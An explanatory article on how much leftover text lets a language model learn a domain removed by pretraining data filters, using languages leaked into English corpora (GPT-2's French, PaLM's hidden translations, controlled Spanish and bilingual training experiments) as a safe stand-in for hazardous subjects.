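# How much leftover text lets a language model learn a domain that was filtered out of its training data

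## What a filter leaves behind, and why languages are a useful test case

Pretraining data filtering means removing text on chosen subjects before a language model trains on it. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict tokens (words or parts of words) in a large body of text. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including knowledge its developers don't want it to have, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Developers can train a finished model to refuse questions on such a subject, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers with a copy of the model can consistently undo existing safeguards of this sort with several hundred steps of further training or fewer. Filtering is an attempt to prevent the model from learning the subject at all.

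A training corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers filter it with software, which makes mistakes. A model trained on a filtered corpus therefore still trains on some text from the target domain, meaning the subject or language that the developer wanted to remove. The less of this text a model needs to become competent in the domain, the better the filter must be, and even an excellent filter may fail if the model needs very little.

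### How a filter sorts text

A filter scores text and removes everything above a threshold that the developer picks. The simplest way to score a document is to count how many terms it contains from a list of suspicious words. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, distinguishes the target domain more accurately by estimating how likely each piece of text is to belong to it. A lower threshold removes more of the target domain but also more harmless text.

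O'Brien and colleagues combined the two scorers to filter out biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers in the hazardous area, then check each term again. They discarded terms that appeared too often in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the corpus without further checks. In one version, the rest went to a classifier, which scored each document in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team chose this very low threshold knowing that it would remove harmless pages. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even the version with the classifier, which needed more computation, added less than 1%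 to the computation required for training.

A scorer that does well on test documents may not filter a real corpus well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiments with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers compared six scoring methods, from a plain search for named substances and agents to a large model with written instructions on what counts as harmful. The large model did best on test documents but cost too much to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier instead. When they added the large model as a second check, the resulting filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge at all. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble the real corpus closely enough.

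Filters also differ in the size of the unit they remove. A document filter that finds one hazardous paragraph on an otherwise harmless page must either remove the whole page or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) scored individual tokens instead. They either left the flagged tokens in place without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Across thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, while reducing biology knowledge less. The text left by a document filter therefore includes passages from the target domain on pages it was right to keep, as well as whole documents it should have removed.

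### Counting what is left

Recall is the share of target-domain text that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed text that belongs to the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues' word list for hazardous text had a recall of about 98% on two sets of labelled documents. Its precision was 58% on one set and 44% on the other, so about half of what it caught was harmless.

Such a precision figure does not carry over to a real corpus, because precision depends on prevalence, the share of the unfiltered text that belongs to the target domain. More than a third of the documents in those test sets were hazardous, and the share on the open web is surely far smaller. If it were one document in 10,000, a word list that removed 8.42% of all documents and caught 98% of the hazardous ones would have a precision of about 0.1%. Recall does not depend on prevalence, but it can vary with the kind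 of text. The labelled documents were nearly all scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a filter built on papers may work less well on news stories, lecture transcripts or exam questions. To compensate, they had a language model rewrite some papers in those forms.

The text that the filter misses, and that the model then trains on, is the residual text. Its size follows from three numbers:

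residual tokens = corpus tokens × prevalence × (1 − recall)

If the target domain makes up 0.01% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the corpus contains 1 billion tokens from that domain. A filter with 99% recall misses 1% of these, which leaves 10 million. At the usual rate of about three words to four tokens, that is about as much text as 75 novels of 100,000 words each.

The prevalence in this example is only an assumption, but the corpus size is realistic, perhaps even modest. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both report "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the largest category on the form that the European Union requires.

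When recall is already high, small gains greatly reduce the leftover text. Raising recall from 98% to 99% halves it, and 99.9% would cut it to 1 million tokens. The formula doesn't include precision, so a developer who can accept losing more harmless text can reduce the leftover text by lowering the filter's threshold. Recall in the formula must be a share of tokens, but published figures such as the 98% above usually count documents. The two measures differ if the missed documents are unusually long or short. The formula also counts each leftover passage only once, even if the model trains on the corpus twice.

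### What developers disclose

OpenAI wrote in the model card for *gpt-oss*, a 2025 model whose weights anyone can download, that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same model, OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by roughly half.

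Other documents are vaguer. OpenAI reported using safety classifiers against "harmful or sensitive content" for *GPT-5* (2025), and its example was sexual material involving minors. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering, including to reduce personal information, but names no hazardous subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods but doesn't specify what the classification was for, so it is unclear whether the CBRN filter from the company's experiments is used in its products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions safety filtering and gives pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples.

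None of these documents gives a figure for recall or prevalence. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no frontier developer had explained precisely what it filtered, how much it removed or how it judged success. Stella Biderman, a co-author, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything." Nobody outside these companies can work out how much text from a filtered domain remains in a commercial model's training data, so the evidence has to come from research models and open corpora.

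### A trace, a skill, or parity

Suppose we know that 10 million tokens got through the filter. Whether the model is competent still depends on how we define competence, and researchers use that word for at least three different things they measure.

The most sensitive measure is loss, which records how badly a model predicts text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

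loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower loss on a domain means the model has learned more of it. If leftover text lowers the loss at all, it has had a detectable effect, but the model may have gained little more than familiarity with the vocabulary.

The next level is a partial skill, where the model can do some task in the domain better than chance but worse than a model trained on unfiltered data. It might translate simple sentences clumsily, or do better than guessing on an exam. Parity means matching the unfiltered model. The competence threshold for each level is the number of residual tokens at which a model reaches it. An exposure curve shows the full relationship by plotting loss or competence against the number of target-domain tokens in training.

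A result about one level does not establish a result about another. In *DETER* (2026), a study of how well models withstand attempts to restore removed knowledge, a model of about 1 billion parameters was pretrained on data filtered to remove medical text. It matched the loss of its unfiltered counterpart after training on 0.10 million tokens of medical articles, one hundredth of the residue in the worked example. Matching the loss does not establish that the model could answer a doctor's questions. The medical articles were also concentrated, whereas the text a filter misses is spread throughout pretraining.

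How much parity means also depends on the model used for comparison. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 33.7% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing earns 25%. Filtering lowered the score to 30.8%, which removed a third of the margin over chance and left some of the skill. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, matching it would not have meant much.

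The choice of test can also change which level a model seems to reach. O'Brien and colleagues' most strictly filtered model scored about 40% on a four-option biology test, against 53% for the unfiltered one. That 40% may not reflect partial skill, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. When the researchers had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models fell to the level of guessing. Small models can be too weak for exam questions to reveal any effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford found this even with their unfiltered small models, so they relied on loss for models of that size. Much of the evidence on leftover text also comes from loss, which is better evidence of traces than of usable skill.

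### Languages as a stand-in

The ideal experiment would filter out text on a hazardous subject, let through a known amount, and test models of several sizes. This is hard because experts have to label the text, publishing the data or the results in full could spread the hazard, and the models most academic groups can afford are too small to show dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford gave that last reason for studying medicine instead.

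Languages avoid much of the trouble because nobody is harmed if a model learns Portuguese, and a researcher can publish everything. Developers of English models have also filtered out other languages for years for quality reasons, so in a sense the experiment has already been run many times. Rathi and Radford cite an early example in which GPT-2 (a 2019 OpenAI model) learned basic French from snippets in English pages.

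Text is also easy to label by language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a free language detector over six English corpora and counted a line as foreign if the detector was at least moderately confident. They found as many as 406 million foreign tokens in corpora where foreign text made up less than 1% of the total. One of the six, C4, had already been through a classifier meant to keep only English. The most common language after English supplied only 0.01% of the training data for BERT, 0.15% for RoBERTa and 0.05% for T5, all widely used English models. Proportions in this range matter for a rare hazardous subject.

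The labels are not perfect. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 flagged lines from each corpus, and about a quarter of the lines from a collection of stories were actually English, many of them dialogue in non-standard spelling. Still, anyone who reads French can tell whether a line is French, while two biologists might well disagree over whether a paragraph on viral genetics is hazardous.

Languages also have standard tests for every level of competence. Loss on Wikipedia text, which is available in about 40 languages, will show whether a model has learned even a trace of a language. Part-of-speech tagging, in which a model marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, and translation both measure partial skill. Researchers commonly grade translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. To test for parity, they can compare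 the model with models deliberately trained on many languages. The main weakness of languages as a test case is that a language repeats its grammar and common words in almost every sentence, while a particular fact may appear in a corpus only once, so an amount of text that teaches passable French may not teach a laboratory procedure.

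## English models that learned other languages from leaked text

GPT-2, an OpenAI model, is the best-known example of a model learning a language that was filtered out of its training data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it learned some French from English web pages. The researchers had gathered 40 GB of text, slightly more than 8 million documents, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and had deliberately removed pages that were not in English.

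They tested the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on translation anyway. Each prompt listed some English sentences with their French translations and then gave a new sentence to translate. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which beat several 2017 systems that had also learned without a supply of translated sentences, but the best such system in 2019 scored 33.5.

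The result surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector called CLD2 over the corpus. It found 10 MB of French, or 0.025% of the text. Translation systems of the kind they were comparing usually trained on about 500 times as much. If a French word takes up about six bytes, including the space after it, and GPT-2 splits it into 1.81 tokens, the average that Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured for a tokenizer of the same type, then:

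10 million bytes ÷ 6 bytes per word × 1.81 tokens per word ≈ 3 million tokens

This count includes each passage once, though the model may have trained on it more than once. Blevins and Zettlemoyer later ran a different detector over OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus, and counted 2.5 million French tokens. These tokens seem to be whole words, because the English text in their corpora averages five or six bytes per token. At that rate, the French text would come to about 15 MB, which roughly agrees with the first count.

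Some of this French was unusually useful for learning the language because it appeared beside its English equivalent. All six examples that Radford and colleagues printed from the corpus are like this. In one, a speaker says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and the translation follows in brackets. A filter that judges whole pages will leave such passages in.

The two scores also measure different skills. GPT-2 could read some French but could barely write it. To translate into English, it had to recognise enough French words to guess the meaning, and could then rely on its excellent English to write the sentence. Radford and colleagues gave this as the reason for the higher score.

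### Foreign text in six English corpora

Blevins and Zettlemoyer's survey showed that other English training corpora contained foreign text, as GPT-2's did. The amount ranged from about 300,000 foreign tokens in a collection of books to 406 million in C4. They projected the C4 figure from its first 50 million documents. Foreign text made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data and 0.22% of T5's.

They then tested whether the models had learned from this text by measuring their loss on Wikipedia in bits per character, which allows comparison between models that split words differently. On average, RoBERTa's loss was 0.87 bits higher than that of models deliberately trained on many languages. The gap was 2.51 bits for BERT, whose corpus contained far less foreign text. In French, the larger RoBERTa had a loss of 1.41, slightly lower than the 1.43 of the smaller version of XLM-R, a multilingual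 model.

Part-of-speech tagging gave similar results. The researchers first left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to read the tags from its internal state. T5 beat a multilingual version of BERT in French, German and Portuguese. Its French score of 96.6% was only 7 points higher than the score from giving each word its most common tag. When the researchers trained the models themselves on tagged sentences, RoBERTa's average shortfall against XLM-R shrank from 12.5 points to 2.65. The smaller gap is weaker evidence about leaked text because it partly reflects what RoBERTa learned from the tagged sentences.

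If leaked text was responsible, models should do better in the languages that leaked most. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. For the larger RoBERTa, the amount of a language in the training data had a correlation of −0.69 with loss, meaning that languages with more text tended to have lower loss, and 0.67 with tagging accuracy. Similarity to English correlated less strongly, at about 0.3 in magnitude. The correlation with the amount of text was much weaker for BERT and close to zero for T5 (0.13 for tagging).

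The researchers blame the tokenizers of those two models, which replace characters outside their vocabulary with an "unknown" marker. T5's tokenizer did this to about 40% of tokens in Arabic, Greek and Hebrew, and a model can't learn much from text replaced this way, however much of it leaks. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and never needs the marker, which may help explain why RoBERTa tagged non-English text better than T5, even though T5's corpus contained more of it.

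Even for RoBERTa, the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how well the model does in any single language. The table compares the larger RoBERTa with the larger XLM-R. A smaller gap means RoBERTa came closer to a model deliberately trained on the language.

| Language | Tokens counted in RoBERTa's data | RoBERTa (bits per character) | XLM-R (bits per character) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
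| German | 37.8 million | 1.63 | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| French | 10.1 million | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.11 |
| Vietnamese | 3.6 million | 2.57 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Hungarian | 1.7 million | 2.63 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Indonesian | 1.4 million | 1.84 | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| Catalan | 293,000 | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| Malay | 50,000 | 1.89 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

RoBERTa did better in Catalan than in Vietnamese with less than a tenth of the text, presumably because Catalan resembles Spanish and French, which had leaked in far larger amounts. It also did better in Malay, which is very close to Indonesian, with 50,000 tokens than it did in Hungarian. Catalan's 293,000 tokens can't be taken as the amount a model needs to learn a language, because RoBERTa also trained on 50 million tokens of Spanish and French.

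### Translations hidden in PaLM's training data

Google deliberately trained PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters, on multiple languages, including French, but did not set out to give it translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined how many translations were in its 780 billion tokens of training data anyway.

They cut the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and used software to label the language of every token. They counted 1.4% of passages as bilingual because each contained an unbroken run of English and another of a second language. To find translations among these, they split each passage into sentences and used a multilingual model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They paired the sentences whose numbers were closest, then threw out pairs that were too far apart or had suspicious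 lengths. This left at least one pair in 0.34% of all passages, and more than 30 million pairs in total across 44 languages.

The pairs were mostly real translations. A translation system that the team trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number from a standard collection. The researchers also read 100 of the other bilingual passages, all in English and French, and found that 55 contained no translation, only things like foreign book titles or two unrelated texts on one web page.

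Languages with more text of their own in the corpus also had more translations (a correlation of 0.94), so comparing languages could not show which of the two had taught PaLM to translate. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples from which they removed one kind of text at a time and put other text in its place. They tested translation into English from French, German, Italian and Spanish, with no examples in the prompt:

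| Training text | 1 billion parameters (BLEU) | 8 billion parameters (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No passages with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual passages at all | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Only passages labelled English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half and had little effect on the larger model's.

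The bottom row is the most relevant to filtering, because the software had removed all the foreign text it could find from the 8-billion-parameter model's training data. The model still translated from these four languages better than GPT-2 had from French, though it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it learned from foreign text the software had missed, relied on similarities between languages that share an alphabet, or both. They did not measure how much foreign text remained, but it could have been a small share. Each model trained on about 105 billion tokens, so even 0.01% would be about 10 million tokens.

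The paper also reports a score of 25.9 BLEU for this model when the prompt contained five example translations. That figure is doubtful because the models trained without bilingual passages and the models trained only on English have identical scores in every row of the results table for this test, which looks like a copying error.

A test without example translations in the prompt can miss a skill that a model learned from leaked text. In another of the team's experiments, PaLM translated much better out of English when the prompt named the target language in that language ("Français" instead of "French"). The average gain was 14 points on chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a translation's characters match a reference. With the usual prompt, PaLM had often answered in the wrong language. The advantage disappeared once the prompt included example translations, as GPT-2's did.

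### Newer models

OLMo-7B, a more recent English model, answers factual questions much better in some languages than in others. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 trillion mostly English tokens. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked it for 1,197 simple facts, such as a country's capital, in 12 languages. Excluding facts written identically in two languages, it answered about 82% correctly in English, 60% in French, 53% in Spanish and 18% in Japanese. Answering in French requires understanding a question and producing the right name, which is more useful than GPT-2's clumsy translation. But these scores cannot be plotted on an exposure curve, because Liu and colleagues estimated only the relative amounts of each language, from how often its most common words appeared together.

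A model with far more leaked text than GPT-2 learned almost no translation. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 167 billion tokens from a mostly English corpus. Their language detector classified 0.19% of the data as Indonesian and 0.12% as Chinese. If those are shares of tokens, the model trained on over 300 million tokens of Indonesian and 200 million of Chinese, about 100 and 70 times the amount of French in GPT-2's training data. It scored below 3 BLEU in both directions for both languages, even with five examples in the prompt.

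The test sentences differed from those used for GPT-2, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. French shares more vocabulary with English than either of these languages does. The form of the leaked text probably matters too. Qorib and colleagues found that, among similarly frequent words, the model more often correctly translated those that had appeared near their translations in training.

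They also tested the effect of placing sentences next to their translations by adding billions of tokens of translated sentences to the training data. When each sentence stood next to its translation, the model scored 27.5 BLEU from Indonesian into English and 22.0 from English into Indonesian. When the same sentences were shuffled to separate them from their translations, the scores were 14.7 and 2.0. The 10 MB of French in GPT-2's training data, with its phrases explained in brackets, may therefore have helped the model much more per token than ordinary French would have.

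Stray translations are also hard to avoid. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on separate collections of text in nine languages and deliberately added no translations, but small amounts still got in.

### Undercounting and the missing experiment

All these counts depend on language detectors, which are less reliable on web text than on the clean sentences developers usually test them with. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on web text in 109 languages, labeled by volunteers. CLD2, which produced the 10 MB count for GPT-2, had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 79.3 out of 100 on the web text and 87.8 on professionally translated sentences. These averages give rare languages the same weight as common ones, so CLD2 surely does better on French.

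A bigger problem for French is that the count can miss stray phrases. Blevins and Zettlemoyer's detector gave each line a single label, so it would normally label an English sentence containing a few French words as English. Their hand check could not reveal such misses because they read only lines that the detector had flagged. Of the 200 flagged lines they read from OpenWebText, 175 were entirely foreign and just two contained a translation. A line-by-line count is most likely to leave out the bracketed phrases that GPT-2 may have learned the most from.

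If GPT-2's training data contained more French than CLD2 detected, the model needed more than 3 million tokens to reach its scores, and a developer who used 3 million as the competence threshold would make the filter stricter than necessary. But a model might show slight ability in French after far fewer tokens. GPT-2 provides only one point on the exposure curve, and the position of that point is uncertain.

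Blevins and Zettlemoyer proposed retraining the same model on text with no foreign language at all to see whether the skill disappears, but they thought this close to impossible with imperfect detectors. Among these studies, Briakou and colleagues' English-only models come closest to this test, but they also depended on a detector.

Some of the skill might survive even on clean text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had each trained on up to 1,000 MB of text in a single language. In the nine languages of the main analysis, a detector run on 5,000 lines from each corpus confidently labelled at most 0.1% of them as English. That would be about 1 MB, a tenth of the French in GPT-2's training data. The models still organised meaning in similar ways, especially when the languages had similar grammar. Rotating one model's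 internal representations, without distorting them, was enough to line them up with another's. When the researchers took the English model's internal state for a question about a capital city, rotated it and inserted it into the German model, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer.

These models could not translate by themselves; Zhou and colleagues needed translated sentences to work out the rotation. But if models of different languages have a similar structure, a small amount of leaked text may be enough to connect a new language to what the model knows in English. That would help explain why GPT-2 learned so much from 10 MB, and why text with translations beside it is so effective.

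## Experiments that set the amount of a language in training

Researchers who assemble the training text can choose how much of a language it contains, so they don't need a detector to count it afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with TinyStories, a collection of short, simple, machine-written stories in English. They had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku translate every story into Spanish. The English came to 466 million tokens and the Spanish to 718 million. The Spanish count is higher because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and cuts Spanish words into more pieces.

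To imitate a filter, they dropped a chosen share of the Spanish stories and trained a model with 64 million parameters once on everything else. Spanish, the target domain, made up 60.6% of the unfiltered text, so a filter with 99% recall leaves:

1,184 million tokens × 0.606 × (1 − 0.99) ≈ 7.2 million Spanish tokens

A filter with 80% recall leaves 144 million.

Loss on Spanish fell quickly once the filter missed a few Spanish stories, and the model trained with the 99% filter predicted Spanish better than one trained on no Spanish. Part of such a drop can be trivial, because a model that has never trained on Spanish gives some Spanish tokens extremely low probabilities. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adding an adjustable offset for each token in the vocabulary and fitting the offsets on text in both languages. The remaining difference should therefore reflect more than how common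 each token is in Spanish. But they measured only loss, so the result establishes only that the model learned a little Spanish.

The model trained on a little over twice as much leftover Spanish as GPT-2 did French, but the Spanish made up 1.5% of its training text, compared with 0.025% for the French in GPT-2's. The stories also use simple language, and each leftover Spanish story was translated from an English one that the model also trained on. These differences probably made the Spanish easier to learn than French scattered across the web, but the model had less than a twentieth of GPT-2's parameters.

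### How the exposure curve works

To plot an exposure curve, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of models on all the English stories plus an amount of Spanish that increased from one model to the next. They then measured each model's loss on Spanish stories held out of training, which gave one point on the curve. Because the English is the same for every model, the differences in loss come mostly from the Spanish.

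Any filter whose recall is known can be placed on this curve. A filter with 99% recall leaves 7.2 million tokens and one with 80% recall leaves 144 million, compared with 718 million when no filter is used.

The curve also lets researchers compare an unusual training method with ordinary training. They measure the Spanish loss of a model trained with the unusual method, then use the curve to find how many Spanish tokens give an ordinary model the same loss. If that loss falls between two points on the curve, Shilov and colleagues draw a straight line between them. They plotted this curve without the correction for improbable tokens, so part of its early fall may come from the models learning which Spanish tokens are common.

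### Confining a language to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues used the curve to evaluate Selective GradienT Masking, an alternative to filtering. The developer leaves the target domain in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, then deletes those parameters. The method is a variant of gradient routing, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2024.

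In every layer of the model, they reserved for Spanish one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units, which process each token further. How training proceeds then depends on the label of the text:

- Text labelled as Spanish can change only the reserved parameters. The training software works out how every parameter should change, then sets the change to zero for all the others.
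- For text confidently labelled as English, which was a quarter of the English stories here, the software switches the reserved parameters off. The model has to learn to predict English without them.
- All other text goes through ordinary training. This includes any Spanish that the labelling missed.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The missed Spanish can change any parameter in the model, so one might expect the method to fail in the same way as a filter. It mostly didn't. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the finished model had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

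965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled.

The likely reason is that the reserved parameters learn to predict Spanish early, from the labelled text. After that, further Spanish text mostly adjusts those parameters, whether or not it is labelled. Shilov and colleagues checked this by comparing the size of the changes that unlabelled test stories would make. Spanish stories would change the reserved parameters far more than English stories would. But the other parameters would change by similar amounts for both languages, so the size of the changes can't be the whole explanation.

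The method made the model somewhat worse at English. Its final English loss was about what the model trained with the 99% filter had reached after 80% of its training. If the labels were perfect, there would be little reason to accept worse English, since an ordinary filter would remove the Spanish just as well. The method's advantage over filtering was greatest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. That is far below the 98% of labelled hazardous biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught.

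Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters. The researchers also tested the method on biology articles from Wikipedia. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which the developer can switch modules containing dangerous knowledge on or off, depending on how much it trusts the user.

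### Why the kind of text matters

Shilov and colleagues varied the amount of Spanish, but all of it was children's stories. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave every model about 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of German, Spanish or French, and varied only the documents that contained both languages.

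To find these documents, they ran a language detector on each sentence and combined the scores, weighted by sentence length, into an estimate of the share *p* of the document that was in English. They then calculated the entropy, a measure of how mixed the document was:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero if the whole document is in one language and highest if the two languages have equal shares. Every document with entropy above 0.1 became a candidate, a threshold reached when only one or two percent of the text is in the second language. About 5% of the corpus passed. The researchers then checked the candidates with Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and confirmed that about 2% of the corpus was bilingual.

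Llama also classed 14% of the confirmed documents as parallel text, with the same passage in both languages. These were often thesis abstracts, dictionary entries or Airbnb listings. Another 72% were code-switching text, in which the passages in the two languages are related but aren't translations of each other, as in forum threads or an English article with a French quotation. In the remaining 14%, the passages were unrelated, as in an English article followed by a French notice about installing Flash Player.

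For each language pair, the researchers trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters. One had all the text, one had no bilingual documents, and the other two had only the parallel or only the code-switching documents put back. Each translation prompt included five examples. The scores are in BLEU:

| Direction | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel text restored | Code-switching text restored |
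|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Published average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The last three published averages appear to contain arithmetic errors, since the rows above them average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. With either set of averages, removing 2% of the text cut translation scores by more than half, and restoring about a seventh of the removed text recovered most of the loss.

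Shao and colleagues' conclusion that code-switching text contributes very little holds for German, but this text nearly doubled the score for translating Spanish into English and improved translation between French and English in both directions. Parallel text was still much more effective, although there was only about a fifth as much of it.

Much of the drop in translation quality came from models answering in the wrong language. In a sample of 1,000 attempts to translate into German, the model trained on all the text produced German 87% of the time. The model trained without bilingual documents did so only 44% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. Its German was also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU against the other model's 17.4 when only answers in German were counted. It tended to keep the gist of a sentence but lose details, such as when it left out "immediately" or translated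 "kids" as "Familie" (family).

Other abilities hardly depended on the bilingual documents. The score on a German test of common-sense reasoning was 34.8% with them and 35.0% without. A few French scores changed by about five points, some up and some down. Without the documents, the models' internal representations still matched whole sentences with their translations almost as well, but were much worse at matching single words, which may explain why translation suffered and reasoning did not.

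A count of leftover tokens can therefore mislead developers. A bilingual dictionary and a long forum thread might contain the same number of French tokens, but the dictionary would improve the model's translation far more.

The result may not hold more broadly, because each model had tens of billions of tokens of the second language to learn from, so the parallel text only had to connect two languages that the model had already learned well. If the percentages apply to tokens, each pair also had more than 300 million tokens of parallel text, which is too much to count as a trace. Larger models may also depend less on parallel text. Briakou and colleagues found that removing translations hurt a model with 1 billion parameters badly but hardly affected one with 8 billion.

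### Effects below a million tokens

An earlier experiment found an effect of a second language after training on much less of it. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, trained a model with 124 million parameters on Dutch alone for the first half of training, then on equal amounts of Dutch and English. They tested how soon the model would apply what it had learned of Dutch grammar to English.

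Their test relied on structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just encountered. English and Dutch both have two ways to describe giving, as in "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer" and "the chef gives the swimmer a hat". Someone who has just read a sentence of the first kind is more likely to produce another with the same structure. If a Dutch sentence has this effect on a model's English, the model must represent the structure in a way that the two languages share.

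The researchers gave the model a Dutch sentence and calculated how strongly it then favoured the English version with "to":

preference = P("to" version | Dutch sentence) ÷ [P("to" version | Dutch sentence) + P(other version | Dutch sentence)]

Priming has occurred if this preference is higher after a Dutch sentence with the matching structure than after one with the other structure. Arnett and colleagues tested the model every 10 steps after English training began. The effect first differed significantly from its starting level at step 120, after 983,040 tokens of English.

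The true amount of English was probably somewhat higher, because the model already showed a slight priming effect before the English half began, and the researchers suspect that some English had leaked into the Dutch corpus. English and Dutch are also closely related, so the result may not hold for a pair like English and Japanese. And a small shift in preference between two sentences is a very sensitive measure, which a model can show long before it can write English.

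The experiment suggests that a model which already knows one language well can start to connect a related language to it very quickly. This setup is closer to that of a filtered English model than training on two languages from the start would be, although the experiment introduced the English all at once and made it half the text instead of spreading it thinly.

### How much text fluency takes

Approaching fluency takes far more text. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 100 million words of machine-written conversations between parents and children. Half the words were English and half were Spanish, Chinese or Dutch. The researchers compared these bilingual models with models trained on 100 million words of one language.

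One of their tests gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar and records how often it assigns the correct one the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. In Dutch, the bilingual model scored 78.8%, compared with 80.2% for the Dutch-only model and 53.9% for a model trained only on English. In Chinese, the bilingual model scored 71.5% and the Chinese-only model 71.8%. So 50 million words of a language were enough to nearly match a small model trained on twice as much of it, but the single-language models were not especially good at grammar.

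Fifty million words is about 67 million tokens at the usual conversion rate. The models went through the text 20 times, so they trained on over a billion tokens of each pair's second language, counting repeats. It would be misleading to compare this figure with the amount of leftover text in a corpus that the model sees once.

Zeng and colleagues also changed the split between the languages, and scores were still relatively high with as little as 10 million words of Spanish or Chinese. Across their experiments, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so going from 10 million words to 20 million would help about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. If the same holds for leftover text, the first few million tokens matter most, and a filter has to be very good before further improvements make much difference to the model's ability.

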